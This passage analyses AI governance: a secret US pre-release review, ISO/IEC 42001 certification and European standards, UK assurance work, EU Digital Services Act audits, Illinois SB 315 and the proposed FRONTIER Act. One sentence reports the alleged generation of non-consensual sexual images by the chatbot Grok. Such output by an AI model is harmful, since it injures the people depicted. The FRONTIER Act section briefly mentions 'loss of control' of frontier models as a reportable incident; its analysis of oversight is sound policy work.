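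According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* first asks what makes a model count as covered. It suggests that officials keep their hacking tests secret but publish a threshold for computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review.

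In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was licensing in practice. This fits the experience of Anthropic and OpenAI, which could not freely offer their newest models to the public. But an applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and challenge a refusal in court. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether developers have any of these protections.

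Government testing has advantages over a private audit. Officials can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and the developer neither chooses nor pays them. But they may have political motives. The James Madison Institute fears that an administration could demand concessions in return for approval, and a secret process would make such demands hard to detect.

### Are American and European rules converging?

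In a July 2026 commentary from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, Joseph Dunne argued that American and European rules are moving towards the same product-safety model. He compared the EU AI Act with the draft Great American AI Act. Both define the product and the companies responsible for it, require a check before it reaches the market, and make companies report serious incidents to a public authority. Dunne considered the American draft stricter because it requires an outside assessor.

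Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, found that the act draws substantially on product-safety law. They also warned that it extends this model to human rights, which may be difficult to assess with the usual methods. An inspector can measure whether a lift stops level with the floor, but has no comparable way to measure whether hiring software respects people's rights. The American draft instead extended the model to catastrophes so rare that assessors have little data on them.

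Which rules are stricter depends on the product. The American draft was aimed at frontier developers, so the vendor of the hiring software would face a self-assessment in the EU but no equivalent check under the draft. The stadium company would probably need an outside body in the EU, but not under the draft. For a leading frontier developer, the American draft was stricter on this point, since the EU requires no conformity assessment of general-purpose models. However, companies that sign the EU code normally need outside evaluators, and the Commission can test their models itself, which narrows the gap.

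The American proposal has also changed. Two days after Dunne's commentary appeared, the draft's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. It schedules audits and assessments at regular intervals rather than around each model's release, so a developer could release a model in March and not face an audit of it until December.

Congress has not passed that bill. The check American developers already face before release is the secret federal framework, which is more like China's filing system than a CE mark that a company can put on its own product.

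## Standards for managing AI and for certifying companies

An EU provider that assesses its own product starts with its quality management system. The AI Act lists the subjects this system must cover but leaves most of the detail to technical standards. Companies also adopt voluntary standards, often because customers ask for a certificate. The main one for AI is the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

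### From a clause to a finding

An organisation that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must meet the standard's clauses, one of which requires it to audit itself. An annex lists 38 controls, which are specific measures against risk. The organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in a document called the statement of applicability.

For example, clause 6.1.3 requires the vendor whose software ranks applicants for shop jobs to choose controls that address the risks it has identified, and to compare its choice with the annex. Control A.6.2.4 in the annex requires an organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and to specify criteria for using those measures. Verification checks that the software matches its specification, and validation checks that it does the job its users need.

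The vendor turns this into a procedure. Before each release, staff run the new version on 2,000 past applications. The version passes if it agrees with experienced recruiters on at least 85% of them and has an impact ratio for women of at least 0.85. A manager who didn't work on the new version then signs the test report.

If the vendor released 40 versions last year, for example, the auditor can pick eight, ask for the signed report on each, and compare the reports' dates with the release log. The auditor can also ask an engineer what happens when a version fails.

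If the vendor released one emergency fix two days before testing it, the auditor would probably record a minor nonconformity, meaning a lapse that doesn't stop the management system from working. If the vendor never tested five of the eight versions, the auditor would record a major nonconformity, because the management system would not reliably catch a bad release.

Sampling can miss a problem. If four of the 40 releases had skipped the test, a random sample of eight would include none of them about 39% of the time.

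A genuine record can also mislead if it is incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a register of 3,413 public web addresses. Its operator excluded 82 of them because its tool might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the tool stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A digital fingerprint of what the tool read proves that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that it covers the whole page. In the same way, the vendor's signed report might cover only the first 500 of the 2,000 applications, so the auditor should check the count as well as the signature.

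A.6.2.4 contains no figure that the auditor can compare with the vendor's 85%. The auditor could object if the vendor had identified discrimination against older applicants as a serious risk and then done nothing to address it. But a vendor that accepted an impact ratio of 0.60 and recorded its reasons might still satisfy the control.

### What each standard does

Organisations can get a certificate only for meeting a standard that sets requirements, which ISO and the IEC express with "shall". Guidance uses "should", so an auditor can't record a breach when an organisation ignores a recommendation.

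| Standard | Purpose | Can a company get a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Requirements for managing AI in an organisation | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people and society | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Requirements for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 | No; accreditation bodies use it to check certification bodies |
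| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary US guidance on managing AI risks | No |
| ISAE 3000 | Rules for accountants and other practitioners who give assurance on matters other than past accounts | No; the practitioner issues a report |

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the effects of its AI systems on people, and ISO/IEC 42005 explains how. The assessor describes the system and its intended uses, identifies who could benefit or suffer, and decides when to repeat the assessment. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific rules on auditors' competence, audit length, and impartiality.

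The framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has four functions, under which an organisation should govern its AI work, map the context and risks of each system, measure those risks and manage them. One item under "measure" recommends testing a system's performance in conditions similar to those where it will be used. This is more specific than control A.6.2.4, but a company can say it follows the framework without anyone having checked.

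The framework can still have legal weight. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence if they find their own violation through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework.

ISAE 3000 comes from the body that writes international auditing standards for accountants. It covers how a practitioner plans the work, gathers evidence and reports, but the criteria must come from elsewhere. Before accepting a job, the practitioner must decide whether those criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Our AI is responsible" would fail that test, but "We tested every release on 2,000 applications before shipping it" could pass. The practitioner would then state in the report what they examined and with what level of assurance.

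### How a company gets a certificate

The certification cycle comes from the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The vendor runs its procedures long enough to produce records, audits itself and has its managers review the results before it hires a certification body.

In stage 1, the auditor reads the documents, including the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and decides whether the company is ready for stage 2. A missing internal audit would normally delay stage 2. In stage 2, the auditor visits the company, interviews staff and samples records to check whether they follow the procedures.

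The vendor must correct any major nonconformity before it can get a certificate. If the certification body can't verify the correction within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the vendor only needs an acceptable plan to correct it. Someone at the certification body who didn't take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

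A certificate lasts three years. The certification body makes a surveillance visit at least once a calendar year, with the first within 12 months of the certification decision. Each visit covers only part of the management system. Before the certificate expires, the company goes through a fuller audit to renew it. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company stops meeting the standard.

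National accreditation bodies check certification bodies, but a firm can sell certificates without accreditation, so a customer should look for the accreditation mark. The British accreditation body, UKAS, has set up a technical committee to define good certification of AI management and has hired outside specialists. Certifiers are therefore still developing their methods for AI management, although the certification cycle is decades old.

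### What a certificate leaves open

The certificate doesn't show that any particular model is safe or accurate. Two vendors could both hold one even if one vendor's product agrees with recruiters 95% of the time and the other's 60%. The auditor reads test results to check whether the company follows its own procedures, and doesn't normally rerun the tests.

The company also proposes the scope of its certificate. A group with three AI products might certify only the department that makes one of them and put the certification logo on its home page. If a vendor replaces its underlying model a month after a surveillance visit, almost a year could pass before an outsider examines how the vendor handled the change.

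Customers would learn more from a certificate for the product itself, but the standards for it are less advanced. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, a Luxembourg government data sheet from July 2026, lists ISO/IEC 42007, on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, as still in development. Standards on measuring performance and testing AI were also in development. In total, the international committee had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more.

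### Why Europe wrote its own standard

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't satisfy the EU AI Act by itself. An organisation that uses it decides which risks to accept based on its own objectives, though it must consider the effects on people. Under the act, a provider must protect health, safety and fundamental rights regardless of its objectives. The act's requirements also apply to each high-risk product, and a provider can't omit a requirement by writing a justification.

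The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality management system that Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires. adamleonsmith's blog post on the draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that "quality" here means compliance, so a product that pleases employers but breaks the law on data or human oversight would fail on quality.

To meet control A.6.2.4, for example, the vendor needs test measures and criteria for using them. Article 17 requires test procedures for before, during and after development, and the vendor must specify how often it will run them. The article also covers duties specific to EU law, such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities and managing changes to a product that has already passed its assessment.

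A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have to start again, because it can use a mapping between the act's obligations and its existing system, according to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026). BSI, the British standards body, also sells certification, so it has an interest in companies using both standards. Still, much of the work overlaps, including assigning responsibilities, keeping records and correcting mistakes.

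### What is published and what is late

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. The Commission published its reference in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. This publication gives a harmonised standard its legal effect. EN 18286 covers how a provider runs its business, and other standards will cover the product, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything" is too strong.

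EN 18286 doesn't cover accuracy or human oversight, so a company that sells face-search software for stadiums still needs a notified body's assessment if it applies only that standard.

Most of the product standards were still drafts in July 2026. Portail Qualité lists unfinished work on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and dataset quality. But the committee had finished a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. For the hiring vendor, the bias and dataset standards matter most, because without them it has no official method for deciding whether its data are representative enough.

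The draft risk management standard went to national standards bodies for comment only in May 2026, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). EN 18286 took about nine months from that stage to adoption, and another three to reach the Official Journal. At the same pace, the risk management standard would take legal effect around May 2027, about half a year before the rules for hiring software apply. A vendor that waited for the final text would have little time to change its procedures and test the results.

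To speed up work on standards, CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional measure in October 2025 that lets a draft skip the final vote if it wins approval at the comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the drafters would then deal with any comments in the next version. This saves months, but companies could spend the first years following a text with faults that experts have already pointed out.

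Delays to standards also make compliance harder. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing, for *European AI Standards* (2025), which calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance. Large companies can pay lawyers to interpret the act directly, but a start-up is more likely to need a ready-made method. In October 2026 the Commission proposed to make European standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more say in it, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

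Some critics object to who writes the standards. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and experts join the AI committee through their national standards bodies. A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the Commission had not done enough to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. Openness matters because a threshold in a bias standard could affect millions of job applicants.

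### The UK's toolkit and roadmap

The UK has mostly relied on guidance. The government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* helps public bodies identify and manage risks when they design, buy or use AI. It follows the Orange Book, the government's general guide to managing risk, and includes a spreadsheet for recording risks and what staff will do about them. The Government Digital Service (GDS) encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it, which could reveal when several departments have the same problem with the same supplier.

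Ghanem and Al-Bander find a weakness in the 2026 toolkit. The toolkit suggests testing by people "independent from the AI project team" and logging that makes a system auditable, but doesn't specify how independent the testers should be or how much a log proves. A department could use testers from another team who report to the same director. They would catch some mistakes, but not necessarily one the director wanted to hide.

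The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has also developed a self-assessment tool called AI Management Essentials. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026) reports that many organisations, particularly smaller ones, find the existing standards and frameworks hard to navigate. A self-assessment could help such firms find obvious gaps, but it gives their customers no outside confirmation.

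The UK government has started its work on outside assurance with the people who provide it. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025 promised a consortium to prepare for a future AI assurance profession. The consortium began work in June 2026 under BCS, the UK's professional body for computing. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step*, it has to write a voluntary code of ethics in its first year, set out the skills needed for different roles, and map the information that assurance providers need from their clients. Certification of individual professionals may come later.

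The order makes sense because nobody can fairly examine auditors before deciding what they should know. But a voluntary code, unlike California's compulsory register, doesn't bar anyone from selling audits.

The government also wants the industry to grow quickly. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* gives official estimates that AI assurance added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and could add £18.8 billion by 2035 if the UK removes barriers to AI adoption. That implies growth of about 30% a year. An industry growing that fast would have to hire many inexperienced auditors, which strengthens the case for deciding first which skills auditors need.

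### Does certification travel, or does it certify paperwork?

Standards for managing AI are easy to use across countries because they contain little that depends on one country's law. The hiring vendor can use the same testing procedure everywhere and add New York's impact ratios for American customers and the AI Act's data requirements for European ones. Accreditation bodies in many countries also recognise each other's work, so a British certificate can be useful to a buyer in Japan.

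The certificate doesn't replace New York's bias audit or the EU's conformity assessment, but the vendor can reuse its preparation for both.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) analysed more than 40 laws, standards and frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42005 and material from NIST. It found overlapping controls, which supports the case for a common process. It also found that the documents set detailed structural requirements for risk assessment but give too little practical guidance on carrying it out. A company can therefore know that it must assess and record a risk without knowing how to tell when the risk is too high.

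Critics of certification can draw on the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". On this view, companies reorganise their work to produce whatever auditors can check. A vendor of hiring software might focus on collecting signatures on test reports instead of finding out why its software rejects older applicants.

That danger is real, but missing paperwork is also a problem. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), which quotes Power, reports that AI developers often keep incomplete records and treat documentation as optional. Without records of training data and past tests, even an expert trying to examine the product itself has little to work with. A certificate that pushes a company to keep such records has some value for that reason alone.

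There is little evidence on whether certified companies build safer AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is three years old, and the rules for its certifiers date only from 2025. Researchers could compare incidents at certified and uncertified companies, but an international standard on what an AI incident report should contain is still a draft. Careful companies may also be more likely to seek a certificate, which would make certification look more effective than it is. For now, a shop chain choosing hiring software should ask the vendor for the test results as well as the certificate.

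## Annual independent audits of platforms and frontier developers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and Illinois's SB 315 require certain companies to hire an outside auditor every year. ISO/IEC 42001 certification, by contrast, is voluntary, and a company can choose which part of its business to submit. The European audits are in their third round, while the first Illinois audits are more than a year away, so the European reports are the best evidence of what happens when a law requires powerful technology companies to hire their own auditors.

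### How a European audit works

Under Article 37 of the DSA, a very large platform or search engine must undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks the service against the act's duties and any codes of conduct the company has joined. The duties range from simple ones, such as naming a contact point for the authorities, to broad ones, such as reducing the service's risks to elections, children and fundamental rights. The requirements can differ between services of the same company. Google has five services under audit, but the EU's code on illegal hate speech applies only to YouTube.

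Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the auditor analyses three risks for each duty. Inherent risk is the chance that a service of this kind would break the rule in the first place, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks would miss the problem, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor would miss it too.

Accountants often multiply inherent risk, control risk and detection risk to estimate the risk of wrongly clearing a company. Suppose an auditor checking whether a platform labels its advertisements accepts an overall risk of 5%, and puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 12.5%. If one ad in 20 lacked a label, a random sample of 41 ads would bring the chance of missing the problem below that level. If the platform had no working checks, control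 risk would be 100% and the auditor would need 55 ads. The regulation requires the analysis but leaves such figures to the auditor.

The auditor can then test the company's controls, for example by checking that staff review each new ad format before launch. The auditor can instead look at the ads themselves, which is called substantive testing. Most audits use both. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), Booking.com's auditor relied mainly on substantive tests, and Zalando's auditor never found the company's controls strong enough to support an opinion.

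The auditor needs reasonable assurance for each conclusion, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative. "Positive with comments" means the company complied but should improve something. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a service that breaks three of 50 duties gets the same overall result as one that breaks 30.

If a conclusion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends what to fix and by when. The company then has a month to adopt an "audit implementation report". In it, the company must say how it will follow each recommendation, or justify refusing and describe what it will do instead. Auditors and companies must both use official templates, which are meant to make reports on different services comparable, according to EU Reporter. The company must publish the audit report within three months after the audit is completed, according to EUR-Lex,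 the EU's legal database.

X, formerly Twitter, followed this timetable in 2025. Its audit report (X, 2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. Its reply (X, 2025), dated September, gives the audit report's date as 1 September. Both documents became public in late November, when some of the conduct they cover was more than a year old.

### Results of the first two rounds

Nearly every service has failed its audit overall, though most services have met most of their duties. KPMG compared the reports from both rounds. It also carries out some of the audits itself, so it has an interest in how the public sees them.

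| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In the second round, 19 services received a negative overall opinion. The live-streaming site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion on either service. Temu and XNXX had not published a report by December 2025.

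The number of negative opinions in the first round is less certain. KPMG's figure of 84% implies 16, but Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* says every report except Wikipedia's contained a negative conclusion. The two figures would be consistent if some auditors found a breach but did not give an overall negative opinion.

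The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% surely reflects some progress. Auditors recorded no negative conclusions on recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos to show. A year earlier, they had failed between 13% and 25% of services on these systems, depending on the duty. But the three shares in the table add up to 100%, so they leave out every duty on which an auditor declined to reach a conclusion. A service can therefore improve the average if its auditor stops giving an opinion on a duty that the service previously failed, as happened at X.

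Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round and the highest share of any service, 23%, in the second. Its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that conclusion once for every duty within the article, so a single failure could be counted several times.

### Clear duties and open-ended ones

The overall opinions don't show the large differences between duties. The table gives KPMG's figures for six duties in the second round. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

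| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a contact point for authorities | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tell people what happened to the content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Identify systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the records behind the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

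Auditors most often failed services on the duty to notify people who report illegal content. The share of negative findings rose from 15% to 43% in a year. An auditor can test this duty by sampling reports and checking when the platform replied and whether the reply explained how to appeal. A reply that took six weeks or omitted this explanation is plain evidence of a breach.

The duties to identify and reduce systemic risks matter more but are much harder to fail. Nobody has settled how much a platform must do to protect an election, so auditors mostly checked whether a process existed. John Albert, of the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory, reviewed all 19 first-round reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) and found that auditors had looked for a documented assessment, a link between each risk and a countermeasure, and paperwork that met the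 law's formal requirements.

The DSA requires a company to reassess its risks before launching any new feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. In at least three first-round audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditor recommended a clearer policy on when to do this. None of these auditors said that a particular launch should have had an assessment, which would have required them to decide what "critical" means. The companies could follow the recommendation by writing the policy themselves, and the next auditor would then check whether they had followed that policy.

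An Illinois auditor assessing a vague safety framework would be in a similar position. The European reports suggest that auditors will readily report a missed deadline but avoid saying that a company has underestimated a danger.

Even so, outsiders have found the reports useful. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* used them to compare how social media platforms let influencers mark paid content, which would otherwise have required testing every platform. But DSA Observatory's researchers and others have had trouble working out how auditors reached their conclusions. The group's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes the reports that disclosed the company's own benchmarks as a helpful exception.

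### Different auditors, different answers

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, advertising, moderation and use of data affected the risks. X said it had a separate assessment of data risks but failed to produce it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for treating this policy purely as a safeguard, without asking whether leaving the posts up might itself create risk.

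Other auditors handled the same duties differently because the Commission was investigating their clients. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised its members that they should often withhold a conclusion on a duty under investigation. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no conclusion on some of their risk duties. X was also under investigation, but its auditor, FTI, did not follow the guidance and gave its conclusions.

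X rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. The timing of the change looks bad, although Albert points out that the DSA doesn't require a company to keep its auditor and that some other EU audit rules force companies to change auditors.

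The auditors also disagreed about how investigations should affect the overall opinion. KPMG reports that BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, although BDO had reached no negative conclusion on any single duty. For the same reason, the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. The results differ because the auditors dealt with the same problem in different ways, but a reader comparing the three services would think that X had done worse.

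FTI's approach was better than the guidance's, because an auditor can reach a conclusion on the available evidence and say what that evidence was. The guidance is defensible, since the Commission may hold evidence that the auditor has never seen, and a firm that clears a platform shortly before the Commission fines it could be sued. But investigations and appeals can take years, and the Commission tends to investigate where it suspects a problem. If auditors stay silent until the end, the public loses the outside opinion when it would be most useful. AliExpress's first audit gave no conclusion on important parts of the platform's risk management, and the Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

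The Commission has made little visible use of the audits. KPMG counts 58 formal requests for information since the DSA took effect, 15 of which led to investigations. By January 2026, three of the investigations had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine for X for breaking transparency rules. The Commission makes its own legal findings, and it has not said whether FTI's criticisms have influenced its separate investigation into X's risk management.

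### The third round and ChatGPT

Companies began publishing third-round reports in late 2026, and some are still missing. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child protection with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. The guidelines give auditors a more definite standard for one of the open-ended duties. FTI failed Pornhub on protecting minors for the second year running and rejected Pornhub's argument that checking every visitor's age would push people to less safe sites. Pornhub again refused to introduce the checks, so the dispute will continue until the Commission or a court settles it.

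Generative AI now appears throughout the companies' risk assessments. Google added the risk that people use AI when thinking about suicide, and TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. X is under investigation over sexual images that its chatbot Grok allegedly made of people without their consent. In its risk assessment, X describes such images mostly as content that people make elsewhere and bring to X. If X's auditor again withholds judgement on matters under investigation, nobody independent will publicly assess that description for now.

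The audit duty now also applies directly to a chatbot. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. The first audit is due within 16 months of designation, by the end of December 2027, so the public might not see the report until about March 2028.

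The designation rests on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says the audit duty applies to this search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. How an auditor should treat the rest of the product is less clear. If a teenager asks ChatGPT about dieting, it might search the web for the first answer but not for the next five. An auditor who examined only searches would review just the first answer, even if the worst advice came in the fifth. The Commission will have to settle this as it supervises the service.

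### What an Illinois auditor must conclude

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 quickly and with little opposition. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the sponsor filed the first of four Senate floor amendments on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May. The bill had sponsors from both parties.

From 1 January 2028 the auditor of a large frontier developer will have to report on both its substantial compliance and its internal controls.

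Suppose a developer's framework promises outside testers three weeks with every new model, and the developer releases six models in a year. Testers get the full three weeks with five of the models but only two weeks with the sixth. The auditor could reasonably conclude that the developer substantially complied, and still describe the shorter test as a material deviation if it might have affected the result. If the sixth model was by far the most dangerous and had no outside test, having complied for the other five would be a poor defence.

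Under the DSA, the short test would probably lead to a negative conclusion on that duty, and therefore a negative overall opinion. The Illinois wording allows a more proportionate conclusion, but it also gives an auditor who wants to keep a client more room to be lenient. The list of deviations therefore deserves more attention than the verdict on substantial compliance.

Assessing internal controls can reveal a problem before it leads to a breach. Suppose all six models had their three weeks, but only because one careful manager kept reminding people. If the release software let any engineer skip the test without approval, the auditor could find full compliance and still report a serious weakness. This part of the report may be the most useful because it helps predict whether compliance will continue after the manager leaves.

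The developer must publish the report with redactions, but if the report is bad, the state would still have to establish a violation before imposing a fine. According to LegiScan's summary, legislators also amended the state's Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations. An engineer who knows that a company gave its auditor false test dates would therefore have some protection if they told the state.

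The first reports may be thin and may cover a developer's controls more than its conduct. The framework and audit duties start together, so a developer that hires its auditor early in 2028 will have only a short record of compliance with the Illinois rules.

### The two federal texts

The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced in July, would both require outside assessment of frontier developers. The draft ties the assessment to a model's release, while the FRONTIER Act puts it on a regular schedule.

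The yearly compliance audit in the bill from the US House of Representatives closely resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor would report on substantial compliance, material deviations and internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have enough power. The report would also have to explain the auditor's methods, list the people involved and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor would have to sign it. The federal audit would cover only the developer's framework, whereas the Illinois audit also covers duties such as publishing a report with each new model.

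The bill partly offsets this by limiting the developer's freedom to write its own criteria. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks and then review them every year. A developer that promised only to "consider external input where appropriate" might fall short, though the bill doesn't specify how strict the requirements should be.

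The bill has the same timing problem as the Illinois law. A company must have its first framework and hire its first auditor by the same deadline, which is one year after enactment or 90 days after the company first counts as large, whichever is later. The bill also lets the auditor recommend improvements but, unlike the DSA, does not require the developer to respond to them.

| | EU Digital Services Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act yearly audit | FRONTIER Act assessment of the largest developers |
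|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company meet its legal duties and codes of conduct? | Did it substantially comply with the act's framework duties and its own framework? | Did it substantially comply with its own framework? | Are its measures good enough to control catastrophic risk? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Result | Positive, positive with comments or negative | Description of compliance, deviations and controls | Description of compliance, deviations and controls | List of weaknesses and recommended corrections |
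| Public version | Within three months of the audit | Redacted report | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| Highest fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

Because the federal fine accrues daily, a developer that published its audit report 60 days late could owe up to $60 million.

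### How licensed assessors would judge risk

The FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), which would also assess the risks of models used only in-house.

Suppose the IVO delivers a report on 1 March finding that the developer's protection against biological misuse is too weak. The Under Secretary receives it at the same time as the developer, so the company cannot negotiate over the wording of the final report before the government sees it. The developer has until 15 March to tell the IVO what it will do. The IVO then has seven days to state in a signed opinion whether the planned response is enough. By 31 March the developer must send the government a reply that includes this opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

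If new evidence showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplementary report, rather than waiting for the next six-monthly one. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment, for instance after a serious incident.

The bill doesn't directly require a developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations. It penalises failing to reply, refusing access and misrepresenting facts in the reply, and it leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is compulsory. Until those rules existed, a developer could apparently disagree with the IVO, accept an unfavourable published opinion and not act on the recommendations.

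Emergencies are the exception. If the IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model or stop its development for up to 45 days. A final order, which would require a full written finding, would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

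The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO values a model's benefits at $50 billion and the harm from a disaster at $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 0.1%, since the expected harm is $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 1%, since the expected harm is then $100 billion. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about that chance, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguards. The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even if the people who benefit are not the people at risk.

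An IVO would be immune from most lawsuits over a disaster, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction. IVOs would therefore have a strong reason to record every weakness they found. This would be useful up to a point, but if every report listed dozens of weaknesses, officials would struggle to identify the important ones.

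The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take a client. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days, the first compulsory engagement would probably begin at least 18 months after the bill became law. If no qualified organisation applied, the duty would never begin.

### What would happen to the state laws

The bill's ban on state rules for frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting would cover the Illinois audit. Lawyers could argue that the ban exempts existing duties, because the text refers to "new substantive obligations". But the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the Illinois law as a target, which weakens that argument.

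Illinois would lose an audit that covers more of the developer's duties, and the country would gain daily fines, minimum requirements for frameworks and a second assessment of the largest companies. Incident reporting would also become stricter in one respect, because the federal definition includes any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model, while the state definitions require someone to be hurt.

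The switch from state to federal rules could leave developers with no legal duty to have a framework for up to a year. The bill gives them a year to publish a federal framework but sets no delay for the ban on state rules, so California might have to stop enforcing its framework requirement immediately. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that keeps the state rules in force until the federal ones start.

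States would keep their powers over employers and others who use AI, so New York City's bias audits should survive. States could still protect children, apply general consumer law to AI companies, and set rules for the AI that their own agencies buy. California's register of auditors might also survive, since it places duties on auditors rather than developers. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal incident reports and could sue developers under the federal act, but the US attorney general could take over by filing first, or could have a state's case put on hold.

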